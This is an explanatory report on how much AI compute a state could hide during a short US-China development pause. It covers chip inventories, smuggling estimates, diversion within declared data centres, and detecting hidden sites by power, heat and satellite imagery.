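# Hidden AI Compute: How Much a State Could Conceal and Whether It Matters During a Short Pause

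## What hidden AI compute is and why agreements must reckon with it

Hidden AI compute is processing capacity for artificial intelligence that a state holds or uses without the knowledge of the other parties to an agreement limiting AI development. Governments that sign such an agreement would worry about undeclared chips, much as governments that sign limits on missiles worry about undeclared missiles. Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to build the most capable AI systems, and a state could leave some of its chips off the inventory it declares.

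Suppose the United States and China agree to pause specified frontier AI development, meaning work on systems more capable than today's best. At the start, each submits a baseline declaration, its first inventory of chips and sites, and must then decide whether to believe the other's. If one side has hidden enough chips to continue the paused work, the honest side falls behind and gets nothing in return. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for a state only if it is sufficiently sure that the limits also bind its rival. She thinks a pact could meet that condition without trust, through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

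Even a modest secret programme looks worrying when AI developers are only months apart. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. That figure is a lead, meaning the number of months of ordinary frontier progress that separate two developers. Suspicion of hidden chips does damage even if there are none, because a state that has declared everything cannot easily prove that nothing is missing, and a rival that cannot rule out a secret programme may start one of its own as insurance.

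### Chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

Developers use AI compute to train models, run them and conduct experiments. In training, chips process an enormous amount of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, to improve its outputs. Running a model means using the finished numbers to answer requests. Experiments are mostly smaller training runs that test a method before researchers use it in a large one. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, whereas many existing models can run on a handful of chips, so a stock of chips too small for one purpose may be more than enough for another.

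The basic quantity is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), for instance, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025. No real workload keeps a chip at its peak speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves.

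As an illustration, assume 1,000 H100-equivalents, a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each (roughly the H100's rating in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training), utilisation of 40 per cent, and 30 days of uninterrupted work, which is about 2.6 million seconds. Then:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

Doubling either the number of chips or the running time would double the total. The calculation treats chips as interchangeable, which is only partly true. H100-equivalents measure processing power but not memory or the links between chips, so 1,000 of them in one hall can do work that 1,000 spread over a hundred towns cannot. FLOP totals also become outdated because algorithmic efficiency, the capability a given amount of compute yields, rises as methods improve. A hidden stock that looks harmless now could support much more capable AI in five years without any additional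 chips.

### Three forms of hidden capacity

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper written mainly at the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide the inspectors' task in two. First, inspectors verify declared uses by checking that a model came out of the process its developer described and has the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable result on a safety test. Second, they establish that no undeclared uses exist by accounting for all the work done in known data centres and making sure that nobody holds hidden data centres or large, dispersed collections of chips. The paper covers only large-scale use, defined as thousands of AI chips working for several months, so that rules on frontier development need not intrude on everyone else.

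Hidden compute falls under the second part of the task and takes three forms. The most familiar is the undeclared site, a place with working AI chips that the state has not reported to inspectors. Inspectors must find it without an address, but a large site has a building, a power supply and a cooling system that other states can look for from outside.

In diverted use, chips in a declared data centre do forbidden work, perhaps under the label of something permitted. Inspectors already know where the chips are, but a person standing next to a running server can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special instruments. Inspectors therefore need something closer to an audit, in which they compare the work the operator reports with the work the chips could have done. Diversion deserves more attention than it gets, because declared data centres would hold most of a country's chips.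 For example, a state with one million declared chips and 15,000 hidden ones, all equally fast and equally busy, could match the hidden chips' entire output by diverting 1.5 per cent of the declared chips' working time.

The remaining possibility is that a state scatters its chips in lots too small to attract attention. Dispersal makes each lot harder to spot, but it also makes the chips less useful for a single large training run, in which they must exchange data constantly. In the extreme case, a state would use consumer devices instead of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports an estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, and concludes that not even the Chinese government could enlist so many in secret. This is fairly strong evidence against secret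 training on consumer devices, but it has little bearing on a few hundred small rooms of AI chips, each of which could run models or carry out experiments by itself.

The hidden stock is every AI chip that a state holds but has not declared, including unused chips in storage. It covers chips at undeclared sites and in scattered lots, but not diverted chips, which the state has declared. A state could therefore cheat without any hidden stock, or hold a large one and leave it unused for now.

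### Two detailed proposals

Two documents work out in detail what an agreement might look like. The more recent is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In the post announcing it, *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, from 2030 to 2040. The two countries make their deal in 2029 (AI Futures Project, *AI 2040*). According to an outside digest, *Executive summary*, each country first publicly declares its compute, and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs during negotiations. Training then resumes under joint rules. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the scenario but speaks only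 for himself, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. A ceiling on capabilities applies to everybody and rises at an agreed rate until the mid-2030s, when development halts at roughly the level of the most gifted humans. AI research is public throughout. The restraint lasts about a decade in all.

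The draft by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, is stricter. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a fixed size (10²⁴ FLOP in the draft's example, which the thousand chips in the calculation above would just reach in a month), supervise smaller runs, and leave the smallest unregulated. Sizeable groups of chips could operate only in monitored facilities. Because better methods can raise capabilities even when training runs stay small, the coalition would also restrict research into AI algorithms and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research. Existing models would stay in use. The halt would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically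 dangerous, which could take decades. One suggested condition for lifting it is that research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a years-long record of solving problems. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for all this does not yet exist.

Hidden chips would matter differently under each design. Plan A lets the declared frontier keep rising, so a covert programme has to keep catching up, though it can use the published research. Under the stricter draft, a covert programme gets less outside help, but the permitted frontier stays fixed, so even slow secret progress eventually passes it. Both schemes required an estimate of what hidden chips could achieve over ten years or more, and that estimate can't be applied unchanged to a short pause, which lasts up to about a year.

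### The situation in late 2026

By late November 2026 no state had agreed to a pause or submitted a baseline declaration, but calls to slow down had reached leading American AI developers. In September the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI made commitments on the pace of AI development. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) examines these commitments and their consequences for relations with China. Later that month Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

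War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these modest steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that make rivals less opaque to each other. It notes that they include no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI work. Official talks on AI had resumed only in May, after a gap that began in 2024, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The same report says the accord that six American technology companies signed at the end of September calls for internal controls and independent audits but creates no enforceable federal requirement.

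The news from November is mixed. Trump and Xi met again, this time in China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks includes this. The same month, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, while Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

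Even with the political will, inspectors would not yet have reliable technical tools for verifying an agreement. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent verification methods. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one to tap the data that chips exchange and the other to measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get round the first three methods until much more research and engineering is done. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state, since that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are.

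Work on the missing instruments has begun. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described the people building these instruments as a small group of engineers. Astral Codex Ten puts the monitoring equipment for Plan A's data centres one to two years away, which is longer than a short pause would last. A pause that began now would have to rely on records, visits, people who talk, and national technical means (the satellites, intercepts and other methods that states use to monitor one another without permission).

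### The estimate as a chain of questions

How much a state could accomplish with hidden chips is a matter of several quantities, and the arithmetic from the illustration above shows how they combine:

hidden FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time

How much computing a state could do in secret depends first on how many chips it acquired and how many of those other governments can trace through sales, production and customs records. A state may own more chips than it dares to switch on, because a large site draws power and gives off heat that could expose it, so it may keep the programme small or dispersed. The total also depends on how long the programme runs. The programme ends when the pause ends or somebody discovers it, whichever happens sooner, so its running time depends on the detection rate, the chance per year that a hidden programme still running comes to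 light.

How much hidden compute matters depends on its use as well as the total FLOP. A state could use the same 10²⁴ FLOP for one training run, for thousands of experiments, or to run an existing model that does research, and these would not shorten a rival's lead by the same amount. The length of the agreement also matters. A programme that would need six years to produce anything dangerous is a grave problem for a ten-year agreement, but perhaps not a problem for a six-month one unless it keeps being extended.

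Estimates of hidden compute multiply uncertain quantities, so the errors multiply too. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for smuggled chips alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a more than fivefold spread. If, for illustration, the number of hidden chips were uncertain by a factor of five and their running time by a factor of three, the total would be uncertain by a factor of fifteen, even without considering what the chips were used for. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the team behind the plan had different intuitions about covert projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remains in their model of them.

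People disagree about whether hidden compute would undermine a pause. Some think it is too small to matter, because a covert programme would have only a small fraction of the capacity that frontier developers have in the open. Others think it defeats any pause, because no inspection can prove that nothing is missing and even a small programme gains on rivals who have stopped. A third view is that the answer depends on the length of the pause. This fits Plan A's estimate, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that the 1.5 per cent of chips inspectors might never find would take more than a decade to yield a decisive advantage.

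## How many chips could go missing from the records

Inspectors can estimate a hidden stock with a piece of bookkeeping. For any country on a given date:

made at home + legal imports + smuggled imports − scrapped − declared = unaccounted for

The first three terms cover every chip that has entered the country's stock. Subtracting the scrapped chips gives the number that should still exist, and then subtracting the declared chips gives the number left unexplained. If the country re-exports chips, those have to be subtracted too. Nuclear inspectors keep a similar account of plutonium and uranium and call the remainder "material unaccounted for".

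A positive remainder can have an innocent cause. Somebody may have overestimated a factory's output or thrown out broken chips without recording it. The more serious problem for an agreement is that the remainder can be zero even when a state is hiding chips. Every term except the declaration is an estimate, so a hidden stock smaller than the combined error of the estimates would not show up in the account.

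The following illustration uses Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling. The other figures are assumptions, chosen to resemble China at the end of 2025.

| Term | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | Possible error towards a larger hidden stock |
|---|---|---|
| Made at home | 500,000 | 150,000 |
| Legal imports | 700,000 | 50,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 660,000 | 940,000 |
| Scrapped | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Declared | 1,800,000 | none |

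The account balances exactly, but inspectors with only these estimates could not rule out a hidden stock of about 950,000 chips. That figure is the combined error, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The calculation assumes the errors are independent, and it is only approximate for lopsided ranges like the one for smuggling. Perfect knowledge of home production, legal imports and scrapping would lower the figure only to 940,000. The combined error can't be smaller than the error in the worst-known term, so better estimates of the other terms would barely help until that one improves.

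### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the most uncertain part of the estimate for China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules in October 2023 and April 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, into China in 2023 (CNAS 2023). Epoch AI now estimates that smugglers brought in 169,000 chips in 2024.

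Epoch AI bases its median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 on two kinds of evidence. Researchers can try to count smuggled chips where they leave the legal supply chain or where they reach users in China. Epoch AI calls the first kind of evidence diversion and the second resale.

Epoch AI compiled the diversion cases alleged in indictments and press investigations during 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up almost nine tenths of that. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It had reportedly imported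 at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. The missing chips did not necessarily go to China, so Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from none to all of them having gone there.

Epoch AI then lowers the total because allegations can be false or exaggerated (it assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate) and because some diverted chips may never have arrived. It raises the total by much more to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that 25 per cent of diverted chips are detected, based partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Epoch AI considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because financial records can expose a repeat offender's earlier shipments.

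Nobody knows whether 25 per cent is right. Epoch AI's range for the share of smuggling that comes to light is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text of the study and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. As an illustration, if 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 600,000 at 25 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI's estimate from the diversion evidence has a similar spread, with a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

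The resale estimate is the number of vendors in China's grey market multiplied by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 active distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops offering restricted chips. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, each generally selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, because the *Financial Times* reported that one seller sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Some buyers don't use brokers, so Epoch AI scales the result up, assuming that brokers handle about 82 per cent of the trade. The median estimate is 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

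Epoch AI averages the two results, giving the diversion estimate more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained around 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal purchases and domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of the Chinese total at the low end of the interval (290,000) and more than half at the high end (1.6 million).

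The rough agreement between the two streams is only limited reassurance, because the same chips can appear in both and both depend on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find. One reason Epoch AI thinks brokers handle most of the trade is that every known diversion case involved middlemen. But schemes without middlemen are the least likely to become known, and a state buying chips for a secret programme has good reason to avoid a market where reporters can call the sellers. The study is therefore much better evidence about ordinary commercial smuggling than about stockpiling by a government.

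### Why the published estimates differ

The best-known earlier estimate, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at CNAS, had a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 and a 90 per cent interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Most of the gap between 140,000 and 660,000 disappears on inspection, because the first counts chips for one year and the second counts H100-equivalents for two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same conversion as Epoch AI: it divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. A newer chip can therefore count as two or more units and an older one as a fraction. A ChinaTalk analyst, Aqib Zakaria, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI set the medians side by side:

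| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

The remaining differences come largely from the mix of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83 per cent of smuggled chips were from the H100's generation. The CNAS estimate puts that share at about 67 per cent and includes more of the older A100. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were from the newer, faster Blackwell generation, which appears in both the Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times* investigation.

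The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. Sellers' advertisements provide a more independent check. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 processors and card listings around 400, which implies about 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

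Customs records give another check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Supermicro case. This figure is only an illustration, because not every server contains AI chips and some of the servers may already be in Epoch AI's list of cases (Megaspeed's missing chips were also supposed to be in Malaysia). Still, an inspector who could compare both countries' records would have a lead that neither set provides alone.

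Smuggled chips might not stay hidden, because China could declare them all. Chinese law does not forbid selling them, so many owners have no reason to conceal them from their own government. But the government would still have to find them. If firms bought chips a few hundred at a time from dozens of dealers, an honest declaration could miss many of them, and the United States would find it hard to distinguish this from cheating. Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and an agreement would have to specify which state declares those.

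### Chips made at home and bought legally

Estimates of China's own production vary by a factor of two or more. A Center for AI Safety campaign page puts the capacity of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, at 200,000 chips a year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), assumes 800,000 for 2025, two million for 2026 and four million for 2027. CFR says its 2025 figure is double the highest public estimate, which implies an estimate of about 400,000. It chose high numbers to argue that even then Huawei would produce only about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027.

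Whether Huawei makes 200,000 or 400,000 chips in a year greatly affects estimates of how many could be missing from the records, though it hardly matters for judging which country is ahead. If each chip is worth half an H100 (an assumption for illustration), the difference is 100,000 H100-equivalents in a single year. Outsiders may know roughly how much silicon a factory can process but not how many of the resulting chips work.

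Domestically made chips are therefore harder for a foreign government to count than chips bought from Nvidia, but they are less useful. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that export controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive, and that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years whenever they can get them. A secret programme could use Chinese hardware, but it would take more money and engineering time.

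Legal imports should be the easiest term to estimate because the seller keeps accounts, but the total still depends on when the chips are counted. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200 chips for Chinese customers by early March 2026, then reportedly halted production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. It announced a restart later that month. An estimate based on production figures could have credited China with all of those chips before they cleared customs. The unit of measurement can also mislead. Before the American ban of April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, but Epoch AI estimates that these chips amounted to only 220,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 is slow for its price but has plenty of memory, so it can run existing models better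 than its processing power suggests.

The number of scrapped chips is small now because most AI chips are only a few years old. It will grow, and a state could report working chips as scrapped. To catch this, inspectors need to see the dead chips, since a certificate proves very little.

### How many existing chips inspectors could find

Public estimates are a poor guide to what inspectors could achieve with the cooperation of both governments, because inspectors would have information that journalists lack, such as the manufacturers' order books. Plan A assumes that such a search would locate 98.5 per cent of chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most chips are easy to find because they sit in enormous data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer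 TSMC. The stricter draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also has an appendix on ways to locate existing chips and bring them under monitoring.

Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5 per cent figure first to "existing chips" and then to China's chips in particular, which could be very different quantities. In one branch of the Plan A scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has around 200 million. The remaining 1.5 per cent would be 3 million if it were a share of the world's chips. The project's size fits a share of China's chips better, since 500,000 is 1.5 per cent of a stock of about 33 million.

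The 1.5 per cent figure is also a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* presents the effects of its policies as predictions, and nobody has yet carried out a search like this one. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is a useful test of the figure. If China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 660,000 of them smuggled, inspectors could miss no more than about 28,000. Even if they found every legally acquired chip, they would also have to find about 96 per cent of the smuggled ones. In 2026 that looks very optimistic, because the maker's customer records for smuggled chips end at a front company or a cloud firm in a third country.

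The assumption looks more reasonable for 2029, when Plan A's deal begins. By then the chips smuggled up to 2025 would be about 2 per cent of a Chinese stock of 33 million, though the smuggled share would be higher if smuggling had grown along with the stock. But the assumption also depends on the Chinese government helping to look for chips in China, and the agreement has to work even if that government would rather not find them all.

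This example converts the percentages into numbers of chips, using a national stock of 2 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate for China at the end of 2025. It assumes that inspectors correctly count everything they find.

| Share missed | Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 30,000 | About a twentieth of Epoch AI's smuggling median |
| 5% | 100,000 | Slightly less than Megaspeed's unexplained chips |
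| 15% | 300,000 | Slightly more than all publicly alleged diversion in 2024 and 2025 |

The comparisons suggest that 5 per cent is not too high an assumption. A single company's missing inventory would exceed that share if all of it had been hidden. Inspectors can't measure the share they have missed, because they don't know the true stock. If 300,000 chips out of 2 million are missing from the records, inspectors see only a declaration of 1.7 million.

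A public survey of data centres can leave out chips that nobody has hidden. A research group that has located sites holding 15 per cent of a country's chips may not have got round to the other 85 per cent, or it may have left out smaller sites on purpose. The survey's coverage is therefore a poor guide to what inspectors with the right to ask questions would miss.

### Consumer graphics cards

All of these figures leave out consumer hardware. Graphics cards for video games do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, and people buy them in shops without a licence. No count of chips could succeed if it had to include every gaming computer.

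Astral Codex Ten argues that Plan A can leave existing phones and laptops alone, because small chips joined together achieve much less than their combined speed suggests. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the size of a frontier run, and it used AI chips rather than consumer ones. Governments would step in only if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s. They might then cap the number of devices sold or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI.

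This argument is good for frontier training runs and phones, but weaker for the best graphics cards. If a top gaming card had a third of an H100's rated speed, 300,000 cards would equal 100,000 H100s on paper. They would be a poor substitute in a large training run, but many smaller models fit on one card or a few, and a researcher can test some ideas on such a machine without linking it to others. Whoever counts the chips might reasonably ignore cards in private homes but still ask about bulk purchases, since a buyer of ten thousand gaming cards probably intends to use them for something other than games.

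### Errors inside declared data centres

Even a perfect inventory of chips would not stop known chips from being diverted to prohibited work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, treats hidden chips and diverted chips as one problem. He argues that under almost any limit on the inputs to AI research, a cheat can do the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors, and that it matters little whether those chips are in a secret building or a known one.

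The most concrete proposal for auditing known data centres came out in mid-November. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) ask each AI company to log every job that runs on its chips, including the hours used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. The company would sort the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable, estimate idle time and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of the projects it classed as harmless, and an outside auditor would check the disclosure. In an example disclosure, 64 per cent of the compute goes to capabilities research, 19 per cent goes to serving customers and 7 per cent is idle.

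Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error in a company's account of its own compute use to about 6 per cent, even if the company were trying hard to mislead them. Presumably this means that up to 6 per cent of the compute could be used for something other than what the company reported. The figure is not an estimate of how many chips a state could leave off its declaration. When Larsen and Dean (2026) posted the proposal on their group's blog, they said they had published it quickly and were not very confident in any given detail.

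If the 6 per cent did carry over to a whole country, it would exceed Plan A's missing chips. In the illustration above, a state that hides 1.5 per cent of 2 million H100-equivalents has declared 1.97 million, and 6 per cent of those is about 118,000, roughly four times the hidden 30,000. But there are reasons to expect a state to cheat more successfully than a company. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal liability, which would deter a chief executive more than it would deter a government that writes its own laws. Two of the loopholes that worry them most are using compute outside the company's own systems and labelling capabilities research as something harmless. A state that controls several companies would have more opportunities to do both.

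In one respect, diversion is easier to detect than hidden chips, because an auditor who misses forbidden work in one fortnight can look again in the next, with new logs and a new sample of projects. If inspectors miss a warehouse of chips at the start, they may never have a reason to go back to it.

### Chips hidden before the baseline declaration

Once an agreement is in force, inspectors can track new chips from the moment they are made, because few factories can produce them. If a factory ships 10,000 chips and the licensed data centres receive 9,800, somebody has to explain the missing 200 while the people involved still remember what happened.

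Chips made before the agreement have no such history. Inspectors must reconstruct it from invoices, customs forms and the memories of brokers, many of whom were breaking the law and so had reason to keep poor or false records. The state can also see an agreement coming and set chips aside before it signs. If it keeps them switched off in storage, they use no power and do no work that anyone could notice.

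Repeated inventories are good at catching changes, but they also carry forward any error in the baseline declaration. Suppose a state declares 1.9 million H100-equivalents and hides another 100,000. A year later, inspectors add new chips to the declared figure, subtract scrapped ones and compare the result with a fresh count. The two match because both leave out the hidden chips. They will match every year after that unless someone moves a hidden chip into a declared site or reveals that the stock exists.

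The problem shrinks a little over time because old chips wear out, spare parts become harder to get, and a fixed hidden stock becomes a smaller fraction of the declared stock if the declared stock keeps growing. A short pause gets almost none of this benefit and gives inspectors less time to reconstruct the past.

Governments can reduce the problem by starting the records before they reach an agreement. Under Plan A, buyers of AI chips would register with their government and need permission to resell them. Some record-keeping has already begun. Astral Codex Ten notes that in January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, the Trump administration introduced rules requiring chipmakers to identify their customers and prove that those customers identify their own customers. Epoch AI believes smugglers had already brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025,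 before these rules existed.

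## Finding hidden sites by power, heat, construction and supplies

Chips in storage show no outward sign, but a working cluster needs electricity and cooling. Other governments can look for signs of both without the host state's permission.

The chips draw power day and night, at a nearly constant rate if the operator keeps them busy. A small site can use an ordinary commercial connection, but a large one needs high-voltage lines and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Almost all the electricity turns into heat. The operator must remove it with chillers, which refrigerate air or water, or with cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water. Most data centres also keep diesel generators in case the power fails. Somebody has to put up the building, deliver the equipment and connect the site to a network.

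| Sign | Who can observe it | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady electricity use | The power company, or anyone who obtains its records | Cold stores, cryptocurrency mines, paper mills |
| Power lines and substation | Anyone with satellite images | Smelters, desalination plants, other heavy industry |
| Waste heat | Infrared satellites, aircraft, drones | Factories, power stations |
| Cooling plant and generators | Anyone with sharp satellite images | Hospitals, hotels, ordinary data centres |
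| Digging and building | Satellites, or ground sensors nearby | Mines, tunnels, any construction |
| Network traffic | Intelligence agencies | Any business that moves large files |
| Purchases of chips and equipment | Suppliers, customs offices, banks | Declared data centres, other industry |

None of these signs identifies an AI cluster by itself. Even a building that is obviously a data centre may contain no AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites could detect the difference. Network traffic is probably the weakest sign, because chips used for training exchange most of their data inside the building. Combinations of signs are more useful. For example, a building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much electricity as a paper mill is worth inspecting.

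### From chips to megawatts

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each. The chip uses 0.7 kilowatts, and most of the rest goes to other parts of the server. The 1.3-kilowatt figure matches the rated power of Nvidia's eight-chip server divided by eight, so it probably leaves out cooling for the building. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to a site's capacity, but that average consumption is only 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. These two corrections partly cancel out.

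The table below scales the 130 MW figure down and repeats the calculation for newer chips. One column uses the ratio at Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre with 946 MW of computing capacity for 1.11 million H100-equivalents. The other uses the projection in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* that a Google site in Nebraska will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028.

| H100-equivalents | With H100s | At Colossus 2's ratio | At Omaha's projected 2028 ratio | Facility comparable to the H100 figure |
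|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 0.09 MW | 0.04 MW | A mid-sized shop with refrigeration |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 0.9 MW | 0.4 MW | A large hospital, hotel or cold store |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 8.5 MW | 4.4 MW | A chemical plant or large university campus |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 85 MW | 44 MW | More than twice the city of Albany, New York |

In September 2026 Epoch AI credited the Omaha site with 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW. If the projection is right, its computing capacity will grow about four and a half times while its power capacity grows by two thirds. Scher and Thiergart put the general improvement in chip performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents that needed 13 MW would need about 3 MW with chips three years newer, and a little over 1 MW with chips five years newer.

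But chips that a state has already hidden don't become more efficient. A stock of smuggled H100s will draw as much power at the end of a one-year pause as at the beginning. The shrinking footprint matters mainly in longer agreements, and then only if new chips keep reaching the hidden programme.

### Measuring a site from satellite images

The most detailed public work on measuring AI data centres from above is Epoch AI's catalogue, which covered 96 sites in late November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or an existing database, and then look for it in satellite images. To tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory, they look for the combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and a substation. They recognised one Amazon site in Mississippi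 because its buildings resembled an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

To estimate a site's capacity, the analysts count the cooling units and measure features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into the amount of heat each unit can remove. Then:

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

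The overhead allows for heat from power supplies, lighting and other sources. At the Omaha site, the analysts saw seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit.

Epoch AI warns that the real cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. The errors were smaller where Epoch had another value for comparison, with predictions between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. But the analysts had adjusted the model using those same values, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar design. When they mistook air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

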